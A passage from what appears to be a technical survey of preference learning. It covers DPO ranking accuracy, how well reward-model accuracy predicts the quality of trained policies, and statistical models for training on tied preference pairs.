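Comparing the same models before and after DPO avoids these problems. Zephyr's accuracy went from 41.5% to 42.1%, and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%. Per-token accuracy went from 54.5% to 54.3% for Zephyr and from 53.2% to 53.4% for Tulu 2. These differences amount to a handful of pairs, so DPO barely changed the rankings.

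### How the AlpacaFarm results treat ties

All these measured accuracies exclude pairs on which the raters split evenly. When Chen and colleagues include these pairs, the accuracy on raw probabilities falls from 42% to 36% for Zephyr and Tulu 2, and from about 40% to 35% for the other two models.

Their stated rule should have had the opposite effect. It counts a tie as correct if the policy's probabilities for the two responses differ by less than 0.01. A response of several sentences almost never has a probability as high as 1%, so nearly every tie would count as correct and accuracy would rise.

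The published figures look instead as though every tie counted as wrong. For all 14 models, the accuracy with ties is 86% to 87% of the accuracy without them. We would see this ratio if about 13.5% of the pairs were ties and no model got any of them right. Perhaps the code applied the tolerance to log-probabilities, since those of two whole responses rarely come within 0.01 nats of each other.

Counting ties as wrong would not explain the per-token figures, which fall further. Tulu-2-DPO's per-token accuracy drops from 53.4% to 40.3%, but counting every tie as wrong would lower it only to about 46%. Gemma-7B-IT has a per-token accuracy of 15.8% in one table and 41% in another, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

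The idealised accuracies are the same with and without ties, including the maximum of 100%. If 13.5% of pairs were always counted as wrong, no policy could exceed 86.5%. The idealised figures therefore probably exclude ties in both cases, so only the results without ties are directly comparable with them.

### Why DPO reverses so few rankings

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

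The DPO loss explains much of this. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whether or not the ranking is right. If the reference error is $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall to 0.47 to correct an error of 5 nats and to 0.007 to correct an error of 50 nats. In the second case, the loss can fall by almost 99% without changing which response is more likely. The size of each update depends on $s_\pi$, so DPO does not initially make larger updates on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

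On the VPN pair, the average loss at the best checkpoints was 3.05, well above the starting value. On average, training had made the policy favour "You're welcome." even more strongly than the reference model did.

DPO optimises the order of the proxy rewards $s_\pi$, which guarantees the right order of likelihoods only where the reference model already had it. Chen and colleagues say that DPO directly optimises ranking accuracy, but this contradicts their own threshold.

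Their results led Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) to stop emphasising difficult pairs in *FocalPO*. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p$ is the probability that $s_\pi$ implies for the human choice. This gives less weight to pairs that $s_\pi$ ranks wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own, the change raised the win rate of Llama-3-Instruct-8B from 47.5% to 49.8% and that of a Mistral 7B model from 18.6% to 20.1%. A variant that emphasised wrongly ranked pairs did worse than DPO.

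That comparison is uneven, though, because the variant multiplied the loss by $1-p$, a much bigger change than $p^{0.05}$. Both versions also sort pairs by $s_\pi$ rather than likelihood. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether correcting the likelihood rankings would have improved the responses.

### Why a low accuracy can go with good responses

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long responses tend to have low probabilities however good they are. Preferred responses are usually the longer ones, which helps explain why accuracy on raw probabilities is often below 50%. Measuring accuracy on per-token averages reduces this effect, but the policy does not generate text from those averages, so the measure is even further from what users see.

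Suppose a policy replies "You're welcome." 1% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million longer, helpful replies, so that each has a probability of about one in a million. The policy gives a helpful reply 99% of the time, but its likelihood ranking accuracy is 0% on pairs that compare a helpful reply with "You're welcome." A policy can also rank a pair correctly while producing nonsense 99.97% of the time, if it gives the preferred response 0.02% of the time and the rejected one 0.01% of the time.

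Zhang and Ranganath, two of Chen's co-authors, turned this objection into a theorem in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They require a measure of a policy to rise with raters' preferences and to weight each response by how often the policy gives it, and they prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second, because the policy may hardly ever produce those responses. The requirements are open to dispute, since they exclude qualities that only a set of responses can have, such as variety.

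Chen and colleagues tracked win rate and likelihood ranking accuracy during one epoch of DPO on Pythia-2.8B. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of the policy's responses with the reference model's. Both measures rose at first. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

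In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. The optimal log-ratio is then $\gamma$ times the reference log-ratio plus $\operatorname{logit}(a)/\beta$, so $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model's errors. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more. With smaller values, the weights changed more, and higher accuracy came with a lower win rate. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the model's pretrained ability to write good text. They tested this on only one small model.

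Larger models show a related pattern. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO and two similar methods, including IPO. They tracked the size of the likelihoods rather than the share of pairs ranked correctly, and used a reward model to compare the policies' responses with those of other chatbots. Making preferred responses more likely, or widening the gap between their likelihood and that of rejected ones, did not reliably improve the results. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps made the results worse after about 1,000 steps. The likelihood of preferred responses had no obvious link to the length of the policies' outputs, so changes in length are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

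Haldar and colleagues tested how well a model's likelihoods rank responses, using data without near-ties. For each prompt, they generated five responses with models of differing ability and ranked them with a reward model. They discarded the 11.5% of prompts that had an exact tie, along with any on which two neighbouring scores differed by less than 0.5. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B ordered 48.6% of the remaining test pairs correctly by likelihood per token. The table compares four methods of training it on ranked lists. PL-DPO is an extension of DPO, and f-RPO is Haldar and colleagues' own method, in two versions.

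| Method | Per-token accuracy | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |

Both versions of f-RPO beat the other two methods on both measures, so accuracy is somewhat related to response quality. But the version with the highest accuracy trails the other by 11 points in win rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 67.9%, PL-DPO raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, similar to the small changes in Zephyr and Tulu 2. Haldar and colleagues removed near-ties and used a single reward model instead of raters, so neither near-ties nor disagreement between raters can explain the low accuracies here. The policy that won 81% of its comparisons still ranked 45% of these clearly separated pairs in the wrong order.

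## How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

The most direct way to test whether ranking accuracy predicts policy quality is to train the same policy against several reward models and compare the results. Researchers usually report the relationship as a correlation between −1 and 1. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while a Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings. The correlation with accuracy has reached 0.87 in best-of-N, but most published correlations in reinforcement learning are below 0.4, and some are negative.

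### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 public reward models, three times per pairing, for 156 runs in total. They trained with RLOO for two passes over about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward, both to label the pairs for measuring accuracy and to score the trained policies.

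Their theory implies that some ranking errors are harmless, so they also tested a measure that forgives such errors. Harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r_\phi; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K)\in S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r_\phi(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r_\phi(x,y^+),\, \bar V_\phi(x)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\bar V_\phi(x)$ is the average proxy reward of ten responses from the initial policy. An example counts as correct if the preferred response outscores all the others, as usual, or if all the others score below the policy's average.

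Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 0.6 on average, and a reward model gives the preferred response in a test pair 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The order is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy does not count the error because the rejected response scores below the average. It would count the error if the rejected response scored 0.7.

Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the preferred response is better than anything the policy usually produces, a score of 0.2 discourages a response worth learning. A reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, regardless of how it ranked them.

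The published results let us calculate Spearman correlations with the rise in true reward. The table also gives the regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
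| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly the better predictor only for the two Llama models. On Qwen, it still counted almost every ranking error, probably because this base model had no instruction tuning and its own responses scored so low that few test responses fell below their average. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce, but this did not consistently help.

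Shang and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same prompts they used for training. When they used RewardBench 2 prompts instead, again with ArmoRM's labels, the correlations were lower for every policy: −0.24, −0.40, −0.89 and 0.18, in the order of the table. For OLMo, the reward models that did best on the benchmark mostly produced the worst trained models.

The outcome of training with one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, depended heavily on the policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13. Training with it raised OLMo's true reward by 0.28, more than with any other reward model, but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's by 1.95. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original's only 0.9% of the time.

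This collapse hardly changes a Spearman correlation, because a catastrophic result counts as just one place below a mediocre one. Like ranking accuracy, the correlation doesn't reflect the size of a difference. Regret does, but only for the reward model with the highest accuracy.

The correlation also depends on which model supplies the true reward. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and the rise in true reward was −0.11 when ArmoRM supplied the true reward and 0.76 when Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did. Five of the 13 reward models in the second comparison also belonged to the Skywork family, and they took the top five places. Among the other eight, the correlation was 0.51. Part of the 0.76 correlation may therefore come from related models scoring responses similarly.

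With a GPT judge, reward-model accuracy still did not predict the quality of the trained model. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most accurate reward model (86.4%) led to the lowest win rate against the original policy (64.6%), while the least accurate (77.8%) led to the highest (76.9%).

### Equally accurate reward models with different results

If accuracy determined the result of training, equally accurate reward models would produce equally good policies. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response:

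| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

They trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and another with RRM-32B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

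Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply but cites that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained against this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' reasoning with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasoning was unsound in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

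They then calculated how well accuracy predicted the average test score of the trained policy. They also tested a stricter measure, the fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if its reasoning is sound as well. The published correlations match a set of seven reward models. The scores of the other six are available, so we can also calculate the correlations without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
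|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The weak correlations for accuracy depend heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B, a real failure that fidelity predicted but accuracy did not. Among the other six, accuracy predicted the trained model's quality fairly well. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the seven specifically to reason soundly, and a single policy is a narrow basis for correlations as high as 0.96.

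*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges and policies with 4 billion parameters each. It compared successive versions of one judge and found that the version most accurate on a fixed test does not necessarily train the best policy. Which version of a judge looks better can also depend on when policy training stops. With one judge that had been trained for the task, the policy's Elo rating (a measure based on head-to-head comparisons) peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 at step 460. The policy trained with the original version of that judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step. For judges that gave only a verdict without reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead throughout.

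Two papers from 2024 had already found that accuracy was an unreliable guide. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, where reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The strength of the correlation also depended on how they measured accuracy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers, and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones.

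Which reward model works best can also depend on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 models of up to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. They again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate one, even when they measured accuracy on the policy's own responses.

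The lowest-scoring reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most. Because it was inaccurate, this did not produce the highest true reward. Yet in the experiments of Shang and colleagues, it was among the three best reward models for training three of the four policies, and the second worst for training Qwen.

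### The same policy with best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both best-of-N and training. For best-of-N, they drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with instruction fine-tuning but not RLHF. They used each of 113 reward models to select among the responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each reward model's average result across the tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

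Accuracy in the benchmark's factuality domain had the highest correlation with the average result, perhaps because avoiding false statements helps with many tasks. Accuracy in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

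Some reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 did much worse than this plateau. Malik and colleagues identified two kinds of mismatch:

- The reward model started from a different model than the policy did. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same base model.
- The reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data did worse when the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data.

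The first mismatch had the larger effect, and the problem remained when they lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325. They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

The correlation held for best-of-N despite these mismatches, probably because best-of-16 chooses among ordinary responses from the initial policy. PPO, by contrast, moves the policy towards responses that may be missing from both the benchmark and the reward model's training data.

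The flat part of the PPO results may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues measured them. They reported the best checkpoint of each policy across several training settings, so a reward model that worked briefly before the policy began to exploit it could look as good as one that worked reliably. They also tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, which left out many public ones.

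### Human votes on the trained models

Most of these experiments use a reward model, a language model or a set of benchmarks to judge the trained policies. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes instead. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and nine reward models each selected preferred and rejected responses from them. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's selections, and entered the nine trained models in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified ones.

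Of the measures Frick and colleagues tested, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when they judged a reward model by its weakest category of prompts, such as mathematics or instruction following, rather than by its average. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak.

The table lists accuracy on hard prompts next to the Arena scores, which have margins of error of about 10 points. The policy scored 1178 before DPO.

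| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

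The correlation between the two columns is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Four of the nine reward models seem not to have improved the policy. OffsetBias did well even though its accuracy was slightly below the 59.8% that Frick and colleagues got by always choosing the longer response.

A reward model can rank whole chatbots well but judge single responses poorly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots in the test data almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy in the table on individual pairs. Across all nine reward models, the ability to rank chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes. Errors on individual responses can cancel out when an evaluator averages over thousands of responses, but DPO trains on each choice separately.

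This experiment is the strongest evidence that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model, because human votes decided the outcome. It is also a mild test, because the reward models scored only responses from the initial policy and none that the policy produced later in training. Frick and colleagues note that other measures may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

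### Why the correlations differ

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well accuracy on one benchmark predicts the results of both best-of-N and PPO. Both responses in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets a particular user's wishes. Six reward models guided a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model checked the results against each user's wishes. The rank correlation between accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

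Ma and colleagues say accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy is measured on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area. That makes each reward model's accuracy precise, but the correlations cover only six reward models, and correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The reward models also did not see the users' profiles, so they could match a user's wishes only where those wishes overlapped with general ideas of quality.

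The table summarizes the experiments. For the Pythia experiment, it shows the correlation between accuracy on the policy's own responses and the increase in true reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward models | Use | Judge of the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tasks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tasks | Flat from 49.8 to 68.5 |
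| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 on hard prompts, up to 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16, PPO | Language model | 0.26, 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | ArmoRM | −0.21 to 0.34 |
| Razin and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 6 | RLOO | ArmoRM | −0.28 |

The two highest correlations occur when the reward model only chooses among responses from the initial policy. This is expected in theory, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Ma and colleagues' result doesn't fit the pattern, but it is weak evidence either way because it covers only six reward models.

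The range of accuracies also matters. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a linear relationship with the same scatter everywhere, and their correlation is $r$ across a wide selection of reward models. In a study whose accuracies have only a fraction $u$ of that spread, the expected correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $u = 1/4$, the correlation drops to 0.40, although accuracy is exactly as useful as before. The seven reward models in the *R-Align* experiments had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a weak correlation was likely. But a narrow range cannot explain all the results. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, it ranged from 39% to 74%, yet three of the four correlations were negative.

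In that case, the source of the test pairs is a better explanation. The prompts differed from those used in training, and the responses came from other models. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy on responses from other sources likewise had a lower correlation with the rise in true reward (−0.51) than accuracy on the policy's own responses (−0.28). However, Razin and colleagues had deliberately flattened one of the reward models in that set, which lowers both correlations.

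Using a reward model as the true reward makes hundreds of evaluations inexpensive and applies the same standard to accuracy and to the trained policy. This shared standard should make accuracy look like a better predictor, so the low correlations with ArmoRM are especially striking. But each reward model has its own biases, and the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.76 when a different reward model was the judge. A correlation measured with one judge may therefore not hold for another, or for people.

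The quality of the trained policy is also an imperfect measure of the reward model. Wang, Ou and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that policy quality depends on how well training went as well as on the reward, so unstable training can make a good reward model look bad. They propose an evaluation method that needs no training on the reward being tested, but they have tried it only on grid worlds and control tasks, not on language models.

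### Where accuracy is useful

Accuracy can be useful for rejecting bad reward models even if it correlates only weakly with the quality of the trained model among good ones. RewardBench 2 scores roughly indicated PPO results at the low end, before the plateau.

In the experiments of Shang and colleagues, rejecting the two reward models that scored below 40 on RewardBench 2, internlm2-1_8b-reward and RM-Gemma-2B, would have prevented the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B and another collapse with Qwen3-1.7B. The best remaining reward model for OLMo would have given it 95% of its highest gain, and the other three policies would have lost none of theirs. The screen works here even though the benchmark's correlation with the gains was mostly negative, because the damage it prevents is far larger than the gain it gives up. But this is one example, with a cutoff chosen after the results were known, so it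 doesn't show where to set the threshold for other policies.

Accuracy on the training prompts would not have helped in this case. By that measure, internlm2-1_8b-reward was above the median, so the developer would have had to reject more than half of the reward models to exclude it.

More accurate reward models also let a policy reach a given true reward with less drift, as in the Pythia experiment. Two policies with the same true reward can therefore differ in how much else training has changed, including skills that the reward doesn't measure. Comparing only final true rewards misses this advantage.

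## Recording ties and training on them

Most preference datasets contain no ties, either because annotators had to pick a winner or because the developer discarded the ties. When annotators can declare a tie, they do so fairly often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena votes, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs.

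An annotator who sees no difference but has to choose will presumably pick at random, and the resulting label looks the same as a label on a clear pair. If two responses are equally good and annotators would call them a tie half the time, estimating their reward gap to a given precision takes twice as many forced labels as labels that allow ties, because half of the forced labels are random.

### Four ways to train on a tie

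A developer with a tied pair can discard it, pick a winner at random, include the pair twice with opposite winners, or use a preference model that assigns ties their own probability. The first three options require no change to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Let $d$ be the first response's score minus the second's. If the label says that the first response won, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, with slope $-\sigma(-d)$. This slope is negative for every $d$, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart and has no minimum. With both orders in the training set, the loss and its slope are

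$$\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d), \qquad \ell'(d) = \sigma(d) - \sigma(-d) = \tanh(d/2)$$

The slope is zero only at $d=0$, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. If the first response scores 2 higher, the label favouring it pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, while the opposite label pulls them together with a force of 0.88. Giving equally good responses equal scores also lowers the reward variance, but the variance this removes carries no information about the true reward.

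Picking a random winner for each tie has the same effect on average over many similar pairs. But each pair still gets one arbitrary label, which a large reward model may memorise if it sees the pair several times. Including the pair in both orders prevents this but adds a training example. A soft label of 0.5 gives exactly half the two-order loss without the extra example.

How ties are handled in training sometimes makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026), which trains simulators of simple puzzles from preferences, compared discarding ties with labelling them 0.5. Across three puzzles and two training methods, the differences in prediction error were small, and neither option always had the lower error.

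### Giving ties their own probability

Two statistical models from before the era of language models add a third outcome to Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d - \log\nu), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-d-\log\nu)$$

where $\nu \ge 1$ and $\log\nu$ is a threshold of perception. A judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds the threshold. In the Davidson model of 1970,

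$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

Here $\nu \ge 0$ is the odds of a tie between two equally good responses. Bradley-Terry is the special case $\nu=1$ in the first model and $\nu=0$ in the second.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set $\nu$ to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time under either model. The table uses the same settings:

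| Model | Reward gap | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.2 | 28.9% | 49.6% | 21.4% |
| Rao-Kupper | 4 | 94.8% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Davidson | 0.2 | 27.6% | 49.9% | 22.6% |
| Davidson | 4 | 77.6% | 21.0% | 1.4% |

The models predict nearly the same tie probability for the small gap. For the large gap, Davidson's is over four times as high, because it falls with $e^{-d/2}$ rather than $e^{-d}$.

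Giving ties their own probability is close to including each tied pair in both orders. Under Davidson, the tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so the loss on a tie equals the average of the losses on the two orders, plus a constant. Under Rao-Kupper, it equals the sum of those two losses, plus a constant. These models mainly change the treatment of wins. A declared winner implies a noticeable difference, so the loss pushes the scores further apart than Bradley-Terry would.

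We can also work out what happens when a developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to unlimited labels from annotators who follow one of these models:

| Treatment of ties | Rao-Kupper, gap 0.2 | Rao-Kupper, gap 2 | Davidson, gap 0.2 | Davidson, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Random winner | 0.15 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Ranking accuracy would be perfect in every case. Assigning random winners to ties shrinks every Davidson gap by half, which halving $\beta$ would undo. It shrinks the Rao-Kupper gaps unevenly. Small gaps lose a quarter of their size, while large gaps shrink by at most 0.51 in absolute terms, so no single $\beta$ can correct them all.

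### Experiments with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu derived the Rao-Kupper bias for random winners in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024). They argue that HH-RLHF probably contains many hidden ties. In one pair, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses only ask what kind the user wants.

They added a correction for this bias to the DPO loss. For Pythia-160M, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with $\nu=5$. For Pythia-2.8B, the corrected policy beat the ordinary DPO policy in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% judged by Qwen2 72B, excluding ties. The bias never changes the order of two responses, so correcting it can't by itself explain the smaller model's higher accuracy. The correction may have changed how quickly that model learned in its single pass over the data.

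Liu and colleagues also used the two judge models to identify ties among HH-RLHF's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama identified 847 and Qwen identified 3,553. They then trained one policy with a tie loss and another with ordinary DPO on the original winners. The tie-trained policy's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the data contained only ties.

That last result is weak evidence that training on ties improves a policy. Before training, the proxy reward $s_\pi$ is zero for every response, so the tie loss is already at its minimum and has no gradient. A policy trained only on ties should therefore stay at the reference model. The high win rate suggests that DPO made its own policy worse by training on arbitrary winners.

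Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on translation and summarisation. For translation, they drew 32 candidates per sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst candidates formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation as the winner, made the best policies worse and kept them closer to the reference model.

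Their Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO avoided the loss in quality. The policies performed about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, but with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the difference in $s_\pi$ on held-out translation pairs, with $\beta=0.1$:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
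| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties with forced winners | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs separated near-equal translations about as widely as clearly different ones, but in arbitrary directions. A difference of 13 at this $\beta$ means training shifted the likelihood ratio by 130 nats.

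Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied. Accuracy was 60.1% for the policy trained with DPO on clear pairs and 73.1% for the Rao-Kupper version. Accuracy on tied pairs rose from 33.1% to 71.7%, but accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%, so a test set without ties would show only the decline.

So the 2024 experiments improved the detection of ties and reduced drift, but not the quality of the output. The 2025 version by Chen, Yang and colleagues also reports gains in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's slides, each mathematics tie paired two solutions to a problem on which all eight sampled solutions were correct. Chen attributes the gain to the policy keeping more of the answers it already got right. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another extension of Bradley-Terry for data with ties.

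### Margins and the strength of a preference

A margin loss uses annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response, and requires a larger score difference for a stronger preference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Meta trained the *Llama 2* reward models with a margin $m$ that grew with the strength of the annotator's stated preference. DPO with an offset (ODPO) applies the same idea to $s_\pi$. Chen and colleagues point out that with a fixed margin of $\log\nu$, the ODPO loss is exactly the Rao-Kupper loss on wins. However, a margin loss never pulls two scores together. Even when $m=0$ for a negligible preference, it is the ordinary loss, which still pushes them apart.

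*ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a sign of preference strength. On MultiPref, this improved accuracy on held-out pairs and raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry training. It matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times did not help. These gains are in reward-model accuracy, not in the performance of a trained policy.

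Reward models for images and video have used ties to stabilize their scores. When two edited images tie but each is better in one respect, such as visual quality or following the instruction, *EditReward* (2025) splits the tie into two examples with opposite winners. Training became smoother and gains on the validation set more consistent. With a single overall score, the opposite labels can only teach the model that the images are equal, although the paper argues that they teach it about trade-offs.

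*SoliReward* (2025) adds ties between pairs of good videos to the Bradley-Terry loss. It argues that training only on winners and losers rewards ever larger differences in score, creating isolated peaks that a video generator can exploit. Ties among good videos should flatten those peaks. This argument concerns the trained generator, not ranking accuracy.

### Tie training

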